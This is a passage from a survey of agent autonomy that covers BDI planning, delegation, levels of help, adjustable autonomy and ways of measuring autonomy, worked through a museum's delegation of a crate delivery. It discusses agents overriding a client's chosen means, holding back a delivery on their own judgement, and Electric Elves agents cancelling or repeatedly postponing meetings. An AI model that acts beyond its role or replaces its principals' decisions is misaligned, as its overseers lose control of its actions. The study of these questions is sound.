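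B can only do this if it knows whether the crate has arrived. It might need a signed receipt from the gallery, because the driver could also finish unloading at the old address. Bordini and colleagues include a similar success condition in their design, and accept the extra computation of checking it on every turn of the loop so that the agent avoids unnecessary actions.

A goal to maintain a condition, such as low humidity in the crate, does not end when the condition is met. Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, note that an agent may never drop such a goal.

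A declarative goal gives B more freedom because it specifies a result without specifying the steps. With a procedural goal, B can consider only the plans stored in its library under "deliver", whereas any course of action that puts the crate in the gallery would satisfy the declarative goal. B still has to find such a course of action, and Meneguzzi and de Silva point out that an agent with declarative goals is still limited by its library unless it can also make new plans.

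### Building a new plan

Suppose no lorry in Rome is free, the Turin train is full and A has ruled out flying, so none of B's three plans applies. But a train to Milan has space, and B has a free lorry there. A person would easily see that B could use the train and then the lorry, but no plan in B's library combines the two.

An agent can plan from first principles, which means working out a sequence of actions from a description of what each action does. STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, describes an action by its precondition and by the facts that the action makes true or false.

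| Action | Precondition | Makes false | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train from Rome to Milan | The crate is in Rome; the train has space | The crate is in Rome | The crate is in Milan |
| Lorry from Milan to Turin | The crate is in Milan; a lorry is free there | The crate is in Milan | The crate is in Turin |

If S is the set of facts that currently hold, and S satisfies the action's precondition, performing the action produces the new state

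S′ = (S \ facts made false) ∪ facts made true

The simplest planner searches forward. It lists the actions whose preconditions hold in the starting state, picks one, calculates the resulting state and repeats from there. It stops when the goal holds. If it gets stuck or returns to a state it has already visited, it backs up and tries another action. B's planner might first send the crate to Naples, find no onward route, back up and find the route through Milan.

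Building a plan from individual actions takes more computation than looking one up, which is why most BDI languages avoid it. If ten actions are possible at each stage, there are a million sequences of six actions. Hierarchical task network planners reduce the search by using hand-written methods for breaking large tasks into smaller ones. For example, a method might divide "deliver a painting" into packing, transport and a condition check. These planners are usually much faster, but they can only find plans that the methods allow.

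Propice-plan combines the two approaches. It first simulates the plans it finds in its library, and builds a new one only if it finds none that it expects to succeed. *Extending agent languages for autonomy* (Meneguzzi, 2008) extends AgentSpeak so that an agent can also store a new plan in its library. After one delivery through Milan, B could reuse that route the next time the Turin train was full.

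Even when B makes its own plans, it depends on its programmers' descriptions of its actions. If the description of a flight includes only the crate's move from one city to another, the planner cannot take into account that an aircraft hold may damage an old panel. It could then produce a plan that fits these descriptions but harms the painting. Meneguzzi recognises that autonomous agents may behave in unexpected ways, and adds a mechanism that suppresses plans that break a prohibition. A rule against flying panel paintings would remove the air plan from B's library but leave B to choose another plan.

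### Decisions that come with a result

When a client delegates a result, it also hands over decisions, though it can keep some of them for itself. Each of these decisions corresponds to a step in the BDI loop.

| Decision | Where a BDI agent makes it | How A could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a plan | When it retrieves plans or builds a new one | Specify the vehicle and the route |
| Choosing between plans | In the selection function | Ask B for the options and pick one |
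| Judging when to act | When an event triggers a plan | Specify the hour of collection |
| Checking success | In the success condition | Phone the gallery |

Even if A asks to see the options, B still has some influence over the result because B searches for them. For example, A cannot choose the route through Milan if B never lists it.

Falcone and Castelfranchi also distinguish two forms of initiative. In the first, *motu proprio* (Latin for "of one's own accord"), the agent decides when to carry out a task it already has. B might collect the crate on Tuesday instead of Wednesday because it expects heavy rain. In the second, the agent helps without being asked, or does more than the client asked for. B might notice that the return journey is not booked and offer to arrange it. The first form is part of B's goal autonomy if A left the timing open, but the second takes B beyond the goal A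 delegated.

### Levels of help

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, B's level of help depends on how far it goes beyond the request or departs from it. Suppose A writes, "Send the crate to the Turin gallery by lorry, to arrive by Friday." A has specified both an action, the lorry journey, and a result, the crate's arrival at the gallery by Friday. B can follow or change the action, and it can achieve the whole result, only part of it, or more than A asked for.

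| | Achieves only part of the result | Achieves the result | Achieves more than the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the requested plan | Sub-help: the lorry gets the crate as far as Genoa | Literal help: the lorry delivers the crate by Friday | Overhelp: the lorry delivers the crate, and B also arranges the unpacking |
| Changes the plan | Critical sub-help: a train gets the crate as far as Genoa | Critical help: B sends the crate by rail and delivers it by Friday | Critical overhelp: B sends the crate by rail and also arranges the unpacking |

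The 1999 paper defines the four kinds of help in the second and third columns. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) lists sub-help as one possible mismatch between what a client delegates and what it gets.

In hyper-critical help, which falls outside the grid, the contractor acts for a goal or interest that the client has but did not take into account, and so neither performs the requested action nor fully achieves the requested result. Suppose B finds that the painting's wooden panel is cracked and would split on the journey. B leaves the crate in Rome because the museum surely cares more about keeping the painting intact than about having it in Turin by Friday.

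The level of help depends on the request as well as on what B does. If A had written only "Get the crate to the Turin gallery by Friday", sending it by rail would be literal help, because A would have left the choice of transport to B. Goal autonomy covers such choices. When B gives critical help, it takes over a choice of means that A had already made.

Each departure also requires B to know more about A. To arrange the unpacking, B has to know that unpacking comes next in the museum's plan. To replace the lorry with a train, B has to know which results of the lorry journey matter to A. If A asked for a lorry because a conservator was going to travel with the painting, the train would deliver the crate without the conservator A wanted to accompany it. For hyper-critical help, B needs a model of interests that A has not mentioned and may not have thought about.

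Hyper-critical help can look like a refusal, because the crate stays in Rome in both cases. B exercises social autonomy when it refuses because of its own goals, such as keeping a lorry free for the hospital. When it holds back the cracked panel, B is instead trying to serve A by setting aside A's stated goal. If A has said that it accepts the risk, B can no longer claim to be acting on an interest that A overlooked. B may still refuse to carry the painting, but it would have to give reasons of its own.

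Falcone and Castelfranchi say that a helpful agent may either propose a different action or carry it out directly. If B asks on Monday whether it can use the train, it contributes its knowledge of railways, but A, the client, still decides how the crate travels. If B sends the crate by train and tells A afterwards, B has made that decision. Asking first is easy if the train leaves on Wednesday, but it may be impossible if a lorry breaks down at midnight and the only alternative leaves at one.

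### Conflicts without bad intentions

Falcone and Castelfranchi call the disputes that arise from such help "collaborative conflicts", because the contractor is trying to serve the client better. They expect most of these conflicts to be minor, because the client often expects some initiative and has entitled the contractor to take it. The contractor is entitled to act when both agents know that the client is committed not to oppose the action or be surprised by it. For example, if A has accepted trains in place of lorries for years, B can reasonably assume that B may switch again.

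A client may object because the change interferes with the rest of its plan. Suppose B finds a train arriving on Wednesday, two days early. The gallery has nowhere to store the crate until Friday, and the guard A hired will not be there on Wednesday. B knew about the journey but not about the guard, so the earlier train seemed better. Overhelp can also duplicate work. If both A and B hire people to unpack the crate for €180, the museum pays for two teams and uses one.

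The two agents may also disagree about what an action will achieve. B might choose rail because it expects less vibration than on the road, while A remembers that shunting the wagons damaged an earlier loan. Both aim to keep the painting safe, so evidence could settle the disagreement. Vibration readings from the last rail journey would help more than discussing which agent is in charge.

Evidence that one plan is better cannot settle a conflict about roles. The museum may allow only its registrar, the person responsible for loans, to change how a painting travels. If B switches to rail without asking, it has exceeded its role even if the journey is cheaper and smoother. The registrar may reasonably object, because the next contractor to change a plan may have worse judgement. Falcone and Castelfranchi mention subordination and job roles as sources of this kind of conflict, but say that the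 topic goes beyond their analysis of plans.

Their theory also assumes the contractor means well. The 2000 paper excludes conflicts caused by misunderstanding or by the contractor's personal interest, which makes the classification clearer but harder for a client to apply. Suppose B's firm earns €60 more by sending the crate by rail. Rail might also be better for the painting, and B can truthfully give that as its reason. A can't tell from the change of plan whether B made it for the painting or for the money, so a client may be wise to distrust critical help that profits the contractor.

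### An experiment with museum visitors

Cantucci, Falcone and Marini (2023), in *Redefining User Expectations*, tested how people react to literal and critical help. They recruited 84 visitors at the Palazzo delle Esposizioni, a museum in Rome. Nao, a small humanoid robot running a BDI program, asked each visitor about their favourite and least favourite periods of art and how well they tolerated crowds. It then used a screen to present two virtual tours drawn from a collection of 344 artworks.

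When giving literal help, the robot chose the most important works from the period the visitor requested. When giving critical help, it could include important works from other periods and tried to avoid crowded rooms. The researchers simulated crowds by adding noise to the pictures and spoken descriptions. Each visitor took both tours, in either order, and filled in a questionnaire after each.

The mean scores in *Redefining User Expectations* moved in opposite directions:

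| | Literal help | Critical help |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tour (1 to 5) | 3.17 | 3.52 |
| Satisfaction with the robot's behaviour (1 to 5) | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Surprise (−5 to 5, where positive scores are pleasant) | 3.25 | 3.49 |

The researchers expected visitors to prefer both the tour with critical help and the robot's behaviour during it. Visitors did prefer the tour, but they liked the robot's choices less. The researchers attribute this to the risks of going beyond a request, which can cause misunderstanding and doubt.

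The questionnaire's wording may be a simpler explanation. To measure satisfaction with the robot's behaviour, it asked visitors how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits you expressed". A visitor who had asked for Renaissance art and been shown some Impressionists might well give a lower score without minding the robot's initiative. The answers show that visitors recognised a mismatch with what they had said, but are weaker evidence that they disliked an independent robot.

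The gain in satisfaction from critical help also depended on the order of the tours. It was statistically significant only among visitors who received critical help first. Those who received literal help first rated the two tours about equally. Cantucci and colleagues describe the gain as independent of order, but their follow-up test contradicts this.

The experiment still shows that a client can judge the result separately from how the agent reached it. A might be pleased that the crate arrived early but annoyed that it came by train. However, the visitors risked only a few minutes on a tour they might not enjoy, and they could compare both versions. A museum that lends a painting has more at stake and cannot try both ways of transporting it.

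### Does better problem-solving mean less obedience?

Falcone and Castelfranchi's trade-off between solving problems and obeying applies to help that goes beyond the request as well as to open delegation. The BDI designs give it some support, since an agent with one plan for deliveries is easy to predict, an agent with three is harder to predict, and an agent that can invent a route through Milan may choose one that even its programmer didn't expect.

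An unexpected plan can be better or worse than the one requested. Suppose A gives B 20 jobs and asks for a lorry each time. If B always sends the lorry, it is late three times, which costs €900 in total. If B switches to rail or air whenever the road looks bad, it is never late, but on one of those three occasions it flies a panel painting that then needs €8,000 of repairs. In this case, A would be better off with the more obedient agent.

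Now suppose A adds a rule against flying panel paintings. B sends the one panel painting by lorry and delivers it late, which costs €300, but still avoids the other two delays. The rule prevents the expensive mistake and keeps most of the benefit, so A now does better with the agent that solves problems, although that agent departs from the request twice. The numbers are invented, and a client cannot always foresee which prohibition it needs, but the example shows that the cost of unexpected behaviour depends on which methods the agent may still use.

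The trade-off also combines two skills, finding routes and predicting what A would accept. If B gets better at finding routes without learning anything about museums, it will have more ways to surprise A. If it also gets better at predicting what A would accept, it may surprise A less often, because it will recognise whether a request for a lorry is a firm condition or only a habit. Falcone and Castelfranchi themselves say that a contractor has to understand the client's goals and plans to give deeper help. Their claim of a trade-off is most convincing for an agent that has become better at planning than at understanding the client.

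For such an agent, it matters which of its mistakes the client can reverse. If B leaves the crate in Rome because it wrongly thinks the panel will split, the museum may have to delay the exhibition, but it can send the painting the following week. If B moves a panel that is too fragile, nobody can undo the damage. B therefore has a stronger case for stopping without permission than for flying the painting without permission, provided it tells A at once why the crate has not left.

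## Who sets an agent's freedom, and how can it be measured and adjusted?

A and B can change who makes a decision after the work has begun. A might let B choose the route on Monday and take that choice back on Wednesday, or B might find the choice too difficult and return it. Researchers call this adjustable autonomy. Frasheri, Cürüklü and Ekström note in *Analysis of Perceived Helpfulness in Adaptive Autonomous Agent Populations* that some researchers use the term only when a person makes the change. Those researchers call it adaptive autonomy when the agent changes its own freedom, and mixed initiative when either side can. Here, "adjustable autonomy" covers all these cases.

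### A share in each decision

A and B need a way to measure B's freedom before they can adjust it. In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin measure an agent's autonomy separately for each goal, as the degree to which other agents stay out of deciding how to pursue it. Their example is a thermostat, which keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but does not choose the temperature. People who disagree about whether a thermostat is autonomous may have different goals in mind.

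Other agents can affect B without taking part in its decisions. If A closes the loading bay, it changes B's environment, and if A reports ice on the motorway, it may change B's beliefs. Neither action directly reduces B's autonomy, as an order to use the railway would, because B still decides how to respond.

Martin and Barber (2006), in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*, describe each arrangement with three sets, (D, G, C). The agents in D decide how to achieve the goals in G, and the agents in C must carry out the resulting subtasks. In their experiments every member of D has an equal part in the decision, so an agent's share is

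share = 1 / |D| if the agent is in D, and 0 if it is not

where |D| is the number of agents in D. An agent with a share of 0 that must carry out orders is command-driven. An agent with a share of 1 has sole control, and agents that share a decision equally are in consensus.

Suppose the museum's agent, the freight firm's agent and the rail operator's agent could all have a part in choosing the crate's route:

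| Who chooses the route | Museum's share | Freight firm's share | Rail operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All three, by equal vote | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The freight firm alone | 0 | 1 | 0 |

B might have a third of the say over the route, all of the say over the driver and none over the packing. Adding these shares up would mean little unless someone first decided how much each decision matters.

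A fuller version of the representation lets some decision-makers count for more than others. If each agent i has a weight wᵢ, a natural formula is

share of agent i = wᵢ / (sum of all the weights in D)

But an agent's share of the votes can differ from its influence over the result. Suppose the museum has 49 votes, B has 49 and the rail operator has 2, and they choose between road and rail by simple majority. Any two of them can outvote the third, so the rail operator has as much influence as the museum.

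The measure also leaves out social autonomy. It applies to a goal that some agent already intends to achieve, and Martin and Barber assume that an agent's reasons for adopting a goal may have nothing to do with how it later shares the decisions. B's share of the decisions about the route is 1 whether it took the job freely or could not decline.

B does have a say in the arrangement itself, because Martin and Barber's agents propose arrangements to one another, make counter-proposals, and accept or reject them. An agent in C has agreed to take orders and is penalized if it ignores them. Any member can dissolve the arrangement by telling the others and accepting a penalty. B could therefore refuse to let A dictate the route but still have to accept the crate.

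### Is one arrangement always best?

Martin and Barber tested their arrangements in a simulation of three ships, each with a radar and an agent that controlled the radar's frequency. Radars interfere with one another when they are close together and use similar frequencies. A fourth ship, which no agent controlled, sat in the middle with a radar half as strong as the others. The agents' goal was to keep total interference low.

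An agent deciding alone could change its frequency in one step. A master needed two steps because it had to send orders to the others. Consensus took at least three because the agents had to exchange proposals, vote and count the votes, but it gave them more solutions to choose from and better information about one another's positions.

The researchers created 72 situations by varying the ships' distance from the centre, whether they could communicate, whether they could sense one another's positions, and whether interference ran in both directions. They ran each of five arrangements 200 times in every situation, with different starting conditions, and repeated the comparison with larger groups. The table gives the percentage of situations in which each type of arrangement performed best.

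| Arrangement | Three agents | Eight agents |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent decides alone | 44 | 31 |
| One master commands all the others | 4 | 6 |
| All agents decide by consensus | 13 | 21 |
| A master commands some agents and the rest decide alone | 13 | 3 |
| Some agents use consensus and the rest do not | 0 | 4 |
| No single winner | 26 | 36 |

Deciding alone tended to work best when communication was down, and consensus when it was available. The percentages therefore depend heavily on which situations were chosen. Communication was down in half of them, which must account for much of the 44 per cent. The more general result is that no arrangement worked best in every situation, even though all the agents had the same abilities and the same goal.

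An agent that can change arrangements should gain from this. Martin and Barber's agents rate each possible change by

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

Benefit is the expected improvement in performance, and cost includes messages and any penalty for leaving the current arrangement. Feasibility is 1 if the agents involved can communicate and 0 if they can't. If consensus offers a benefit of 0.3 at a cost of 0.1, its desirability is 0.2 and the agents switch to it. If the radio is down, its desirability is 0 and they keep their current arrangement.

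Martin and Barber report that agents that adapt in this way can perform significantly better than agents that keep one arrangement throughout. Barber, Goel and Martin had also compared fixed and changing arrangements in 2000. Frasheri and colleagues object that the agents in this line of work chose an arrangement by looking it up in data from earlier runs, not by reasoning about it. This fairly describes the 2006 set-up, in which the agents had a record of how every arrangement had performed in every situation. Martin and Barber had already reported that a simple set of rules gave similar results, but a freight firm would have to write such rules without having tried each route 200 times.

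### Adjustment from both sides

Unlike the radar agents, a client and a contractor are not equals with a common purpose. In *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001) ask how the client and the contractor can each change the terms of a delegation. They use "social autonomy" broadly to mean the contractor's freedom within the whole relationship, and they identify four dimensions along which it can increase or decrease.

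| Dimension | B has more freedom | B has less freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Openness of the delegation | "Get the crate to Turin by Friday" | "Put the crate on Thursday's nine o'clock train" |
| Initiative in starting or restarting negotiation | B may propose Saturday if the train is cancelled | B must wait for A to raise the matter |
| Control, meaning feedback and intervention | A checks that the crate has arrived | A gets hourly reports and can redirect the lorry |
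| Strength of the delegation | A silently relies on B's usual Thursday run | A and B have an explicit agreement |

The first dimension is mostly goal autonomy in the sense used here. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the second meta-autonomy. It includes a contractor's freedom to reopen negotiations and try to change a goal it has already accepted, which Barber and Martin's measure omits.

A can widen one dimension of B's freedom while narrowing another, for example by letting B choose the route but requiring a report every hour. A single number would not show both changes.

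A client usually adjusts an agent's freedom because its trust in the agent has changed. For example, if B's records show that last month's crate spent a night at 31 degrees, A can choose the depot itself and leave the rest of the route to B.

The contractor, B, adjusts its freedom when it disagrees with how much A trusts it. If A trusts B too much, for example by leaving it to judge the condition of a panel when B has only carried bronzes, B should narrow its own freedom by asking for instructions. If A trusts B too little, B has a reason to ask for more freedom, or to take it by giving critical help. A and B may also disagree about the circumstances rather than B's ability. B may be confident of its route-planning on an ordinary day but not during a flood.

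Some evidence suggests that it helps to let both the person and the agent adjust the agent's autonomy. Frasheri and colleagues cite Hardin and Goodrich (2009), who compared three systems in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. The system that let either of them make adjustments found more victims than the two that let only the person or only the agent do so.

### Returning a decision is not refusing a job

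When B asks A to choose between road and rail, B gives up some goal autonomy but keeps the goal. If A answers "No, you choose", B still has to get the crate to Turin and will be at fault if it does nothing. If B had refused the job, the same answer would have had no effect, and A would have needed to find another carrier.

The timing of B's request also matters. If B has not yet accepted the job when it asks A to choose the route, it is bargaining over terms and so using its social autonomy. Once B has agreed to choose the route itself, making the same request means asking A to change the agreement.

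B can also misuse its power to return decisions by asking the museum to approve every stop, so that the museum shares the blame for anything that goes wrong. The museum would then be paying for a contractor's judgement while supplying most of it itself. But if A penalises every question, B will guess when it should have asked.

### When should an agent ask a person?

An agent that can return a decision to a person still has to account for whether anyone will answer in time. This problem arose in Electric Elves, a University of Southern California system of personal-assistant agents that rescheduled their users' meetings. In an early version, the agents learned from examples when to act alone. One agent cancelled a research group's weekly meeting because its user had not answered before a time limit. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, without accounting for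 the other people who were waiting.

Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, traced such failures partly to the idea that an agent hands over a decision permanently. They replaced it with transfer-of-control strategies, which are planned sequences of steps. An agent can ask a person, wait, and then take the decision back. It can also postpone the deadline, for example by delaying a meeting to give its user longer to reply. The agents chose a strategy with a Markov decision process, a model that assigns probabilities to what may follow each step and values to the outcomes. Those values include the burden that waiting places on other people.

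Suppose B's lorry breaks down at midnight and a train leaves at 1 a.m. The museum's registrar would decide better than B whether the painting can go by rail, but may be asleep. On average, the registrar's choice is worth €500 to A and B's is worth €300. If nobody decides before the train leaves, A gets nothing. The registrar has a 40 per cent chance of answering by 12:50 a.m. and a 50 per cent chance of answering by 1 a.m.

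- If B decides at once, the expected value is €300.
- If B asks and leaves the decision with the registrar, it is 0.5 × 500 = €250.
- If B asks, but decides for itself at ten to one if it has no answer, it is 0.4 × 500 + 0.6 × 300 = €380.
- If B pays €40 to reserve a place on a six o'clock train, and the registrar has a 90 per cent chance of answering by then, it is 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 300 − 40 = €440.

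B should take the decision back only if its own choice is likely to be acceptable. If B knows so little about panels that its choice would cost A €1,000 on average, the third strategy has an expected value of 0.4 × 500 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −€400. B should then leave the decision with the registrar and risk missing the train. The cancelled research meeting was a mistake of this kind, because the agent acted after a time limit even though its own choice was poor.

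On the scale of automation by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens when a person doesn't respond. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action and proceeds if they don't. If the registrar doesn't reply, the painting therefore goes on the train only at level 6.

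### Agents that adjust how readily they help

Frasheri and colleagues, at Mälardalen University in Sweden, simulated agents that decide whether to take on one another's tasks, whereas Electric Elves concerned decisions about a task already accepted. Each agent's willingness to give help is the probability that it will accept a request. An agent that accepts permanently drops whatever it was doing.

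In the first set of simulations, some tasks depended on a task that another agent could perform. An agent that got no help could attempt a dependent task alone, with about a 30 per cent chance of success. When one task in ten was dependent and no agent was willing to help, the agents completed about 30 per cent of their dependent tasks. Willing agents completed more and dropped only slightly more tasks. But when every task was dependent, their completion rate fell back to about 30 per cent, and they dropped more tasks than in any other condition. They received so many requests that they kept abandoning one task for the next.

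The researchers then let agents adjust their willingness. An agent that had dropped more than 70 per cent of its tasks lowered its willingness by 0.05, and one that had dropped less than 30 per cent raised it by the same amount. Between those limits, an agent's adjustment depended on whether its record was improving. When few tasks depended on others, populations that adjusted this way completed more dependent tasks than populations with fixed willingness.

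A second set added a willingness to ask for help, with an agent certain to ask if it lacked the battery power, equipment, knowledge or abilities for a task. It also exposed helpful agents to exploitation. The researchers put one agent that always helped at first among others that at first never helped and always asked. Under the original rule, most of the dependent tasks the helpful agent attempted were for others. Under a revised rule, each agent kept a record of who had helped it, and could cut its willingness to help an unhelpful requester to as little as 0.1. The helpful agent then spent most of its effort on dependent tasks of its own. A selfish agent prospered for longer in a population of 30 than in one of 10, because the others needed more encounters to discover that it was selfish.

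These results come from three runs for each setting, with abstract tasks and only two starting types of agent. In the test with one helpful agent, the runs under the revised rule also lasted three hours instead of one, so only proportions are comparable. The results still show a contractor adjusting its use of social autonomy in response to trust, which the radar experiments do not. Willingness does not measure that autonomy, because an agent that accepts every request has a willingness of 1 whether it is generous or unable to decline.

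### Two current schemes

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a decision for its developer, separate from how capable the agent is. They illustrate this by giving the same agent, with the same tools, the same research request at each of their five levels of autonomy. Their "user" is whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. A therefore counts as B's user for the crate, even though A is outside B's firm.

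At the first level, where the user is an operator, A would plan the journey and B would suggest trains when asked. As a collaborator, A could edit B's plan, do some of the work and take control if B went wrong. As a consultant, A could comment on the plan and ask for changes, but B would make them, and A might have no way to take over. At the two highest levels, A would be only an approver and then only an observer.

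These levels resemble Barber and Martin's shares, with more attention to how the parties communicate. They also have the same limit, since every level begins after someone has made a request, and the levels differ in the user's part in fulfilling it. A collaborator-level agent can hand back a step when it meets a paywall, but a paywall is a problem with the means of reaching the goal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) adapts this and similar schemes to supply chains and explicitly assumes that a human owns the goal at every level.

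Trumpler and colleagues replace the levels with a continuous score for each task, based on delegation, consultation and collaboration. They tried it in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each firm orders stock from the next. Overall, autonomy was only weakly linked to costs. Firms nearer the producer did better with more autonomy, while firms nearer the customer did worse, which fits Martin and Barber's finding that the best arrangement depends on the situation. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. B's firm could use this to check what B is able to do before its first delivery, though the firm could not learn from the code alone how often B will consult anyone.

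*Overlaying Governance* takes the other approach and adjusts an agent's permissions. Each time the agent attempts an action, the system checks it against the agent's identity, the current delegation and the resources within its scope. An ordinary access token keeps the terms it had when the client issued it, but this system rechecks any conditions each time. If A lets B open the loading bay only while a guard is on duty and the guard leaves early, B loses access without A having to send a message. When B passes authority to a driver, the driver's scope must be narrower than B's, perhaps covering the bay but not the picture store.

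Such limits reduce how much A has to trust B. If A doubts B's choice of depot, it can withhold permission to use the unheated ones instead of watching every booking. However, the limits apply only to the means B uses. The framework models delegation on the contractual transfer of duties, with a delegator, a delegate and a party to whom the duty is owed, but none of its six requirements for authorising agents gives the delegate a right to decline.

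## Can an agent without beliefs, desires and intentions have either kind of autonomy?

A BDI agent can look for another train when the railway cancels its first choice, and it can turn down a job if its designer adds a goal filter. This doesn't show that an agent needs explicit beliefs, desires and intentions to do these things. Three claims about BDI architectures and autonomy are easy to confuse:

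- Sufficiency: every agent with a BDI architecture has both social and goal autonomy.
- Necessity: only agents with a BDI architecture can have either.
- Convenience: a BDI architecture makes both kinds of autonomy easier to build, check and explain.

An agent can have beliefs, desires and intentions and still lack either kind of autonomy. The BDI decision cycle has no step for deciding whether to serve a client, and some BDI languages make goal adoption the default. In Jason, an "achieve" message makes the receiving agent adopt the goal automatically, as *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains. The programmer can add a social acceptance function that discards messages from unsuitable senders. But if the function only checks whether the sender has the power to give orders, the agent accepts every job from an authorised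 sender, however bad the job is. If the firm had authorised A, B would then take any crate A sent. A BDI agent can also lack goal autonomy, because if its library holds only one delivery plan, it has no choice of plan.

### The case for necessity

Suppose A offers B €300 for delivery on Friday and B declines. If B declined because it rejects one message in ten at random, it had no reason to refuse. To refuse for a reason, B has to compare the offer with a goal, such as making a profit, using information about the world, such as the cost of a lorry. The goal looks like a desire, and the information looks like a belief.

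Negotiation seems to require B to represent A's goals too. When A and B moved the delivery to Saturday, each used figures for what the other stood to gain. Without those figures, B could not have worked out that A might accept a later date, or which of them should concede.

If B agrees on Monday to do a job, some record of that decision has to last until Friday, even if better offers arrive. An intention can serve as that record. Falcone and Castelfranchi also make intention a condition of strict delegation, so by their definition an agent without intentions can never be a party to a contract, although a client can still rely on it.

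These arguments show that an autonomous agent must be able to compare, anticipate and remember, but not that it needs a separate data structure for beliefs, desires and intentions. Much simpler programs can perform some of the same functions.

### A program with a price list

Suppose the freight firm replaces B with a short program that looks up what a delivery would cost on each day, adds 10 per cent, and sends the client the prices. It rejects any lower offer. A delivery costs €400 on Friday and €250 on Saturday, so the program quotes €440 and €275. A still values delivery at €600 on Friday and €500 on Saturday, so it would gain €160 from the Friday quote and €225 from the Saturday one, and it chooses Saturday. The program has changed the delivery date without any information about A's goals.

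B gained €125 in the earlier bargain, whereas this program gains €25, so knowing what A wanted was worth €100 to the firm. The program still influenced the terms without that information.

Someone who thinks autonomy requires beliefs, desires and intentions could answer that the cost list is a belief and the 10 per cent margin is a desire. The cost list can reasonably count as a belief, since Rao and Georgeff allow beliefs to be as simple as variables. The margin is less convincing as a desire, because the program only multiplies by 1.1 and does not represent profit as something to bring about. If every number that affects a decision counted as a belief or a desire, the necessity claim would be true of almost any program that makes decisions, and it would no longer give a designer a reason to use a BDI architecture.

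### Accounts that include simpler agents

Several researchers define delegation or autonomy in ways that don't require the contractor to have a mind-like design. Falcone and Castelfranchi say that, at the most basic level, a cognitive agent can delegate to a non-cognitive one. The museum delegates in this sense when it relies on a thermostat to keep its picture store at 20 degrees. This shows that a contractor needs no beliefs or intentions, but it leaves open whether such a contractor can be autonomous, since the thermostat doesn't choose the temperature.

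The software platform KEA comes closer to social autonomy. In conventional dynamic linking, a running program connects to a library of functions, and the library cannot refuse. Nowostawski and Purvis describe how KEA lets the called agent refuse, so that the caller has to try an alternative. A successful connection lasts for one task, after which the caller must ask again. The mechanism only requires that an agent can return a refusal. Whether the agent has social autonomy depends on what makes it refuse, which the agent's programmer decides.

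In *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, Sanchis (2007) set out to define autonomy for both cognitive and non-cognitive agents. An attribute is a simple property that an agent clearly has or lacks, such as the ability to move between computers or to copy itself. An agent is autonomous with regard to an attribute if it has several policies for using that attribute, chooses among them nondeterministically, and can change policy while running, which rules out a thermostat.

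A deterministic component first selects a policy that suits the circumstances. A random component then keeps that policy, replaces it with another, or selects an "empty" policy, which means not using the attribute. Sanchis tested the design on a program that moved between Linux computers, collected the names of the users logged in to each, and emailed the results to its owner. The program could tour the computers and return to its starting point, or pick each destination at random, and the empty policy made it stop permanently.

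Sanchis includes the random component to protect the agent from recurring explicit or implicit commands. But randomness is a poor substitute for control over a decision. If the program had a 5 per cent chance of choosing the empty policy at each computer, it would more likely than not stop within 14 choices, for no reason related to its task. A freight agent built this way would sometimes leave a well-paid crate in Rome. A predictable rule, such as the two-tonne limit, gives a firm more control over what it carries.

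The deterministic component is more useful here because it shows that a program can choose among policies according to circumstances without representing goals. However, the model does not cover refusing a client. Sanchis calls it "nonsocial" because its definition involves no second agent, and suggests combining it with a model of social autonomy in later work.

### Autonomy as a set of algorithms

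Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, define a robot's autonomy by the algorithms it can perform. Its behaviour potential, BP, is the set of all the sequences of states its algorithm can produce within a time limit. Its success potential, SP, is the set of those sequences that pass through a goal state. The proportion that succeed is the robot's fulfilment:

fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

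A fulfilment of 1 means the robot always reaches its goal without help. These definitions apply to any algorithm, even an irrational one, however the designer produced it. Two robots that produce the same sequences get the same score, even if only one has a BDI architecture.

Fulfilment does not measure goal autonomy, however. Goodrich and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that controls an air conditioner to keep a room at or below a set temperature. With a powerful enough air conditioner and enough time, the thermostat's fulfilment is 1, although it has only one way to cool the room. Fulfilment is closer to self-sufficiency, since it shows how often an agent would need help.

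Goodrich and colleagues also address the view that autonomy requires self-directedness, or freedom from outside control. They argue that a self-directed agent would need algorithms to select goals, process knowledge and choose actions, so their measures would apply to those algorithms as well. On this argument, self-directedness requires nothing beyond computation. But the algorithms may still need something that works like a belief or a goal, as the phrase "process knowledge" suggests.

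### A program that discovers its own goals

Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, started with a rule-based program that had no representation of goals. Its task was to stack three blocks, with A on B and B on C, on any of four places on a table. The researchers ran it from all 120 possible starting arrangements. A second component observed the states and actions, and kept the conditions that were true at the end of every run but not all the time. From these it inferred that the program's goals were to have A on B, B on C, and nothing on A.

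The researchers then gave a planning algorithm the inferred goals and the action descriptions that the component had also learned. In one run, the original program had put A on B and then had to take A off again to move B, so it used four moves where three would have been enough. The planner removed the wasted move. Botelho and colleagues say an agent adopts its discovered goals when they shape its later behaviour in this way, although they describe this part of the work as small and exploratory.

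The experiment shows that a programmer does not have to write an agent's goals into it explicitly. But the improved version is poor evidence that an agent can do without goals, because once it has adopted them, it plans from an explicit list of them. The original program is better evidence, because it built the right stack from 120 different arrangements, and adapted its moves to each one, before anything in the system represented a goal.

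The set-up was favourable because every run succeeded, the observing component could tell when a run had ended, and each action always had the same effects. The program had no client whose requests it could have refused, so the experiment is relevant only to goal autonomy.

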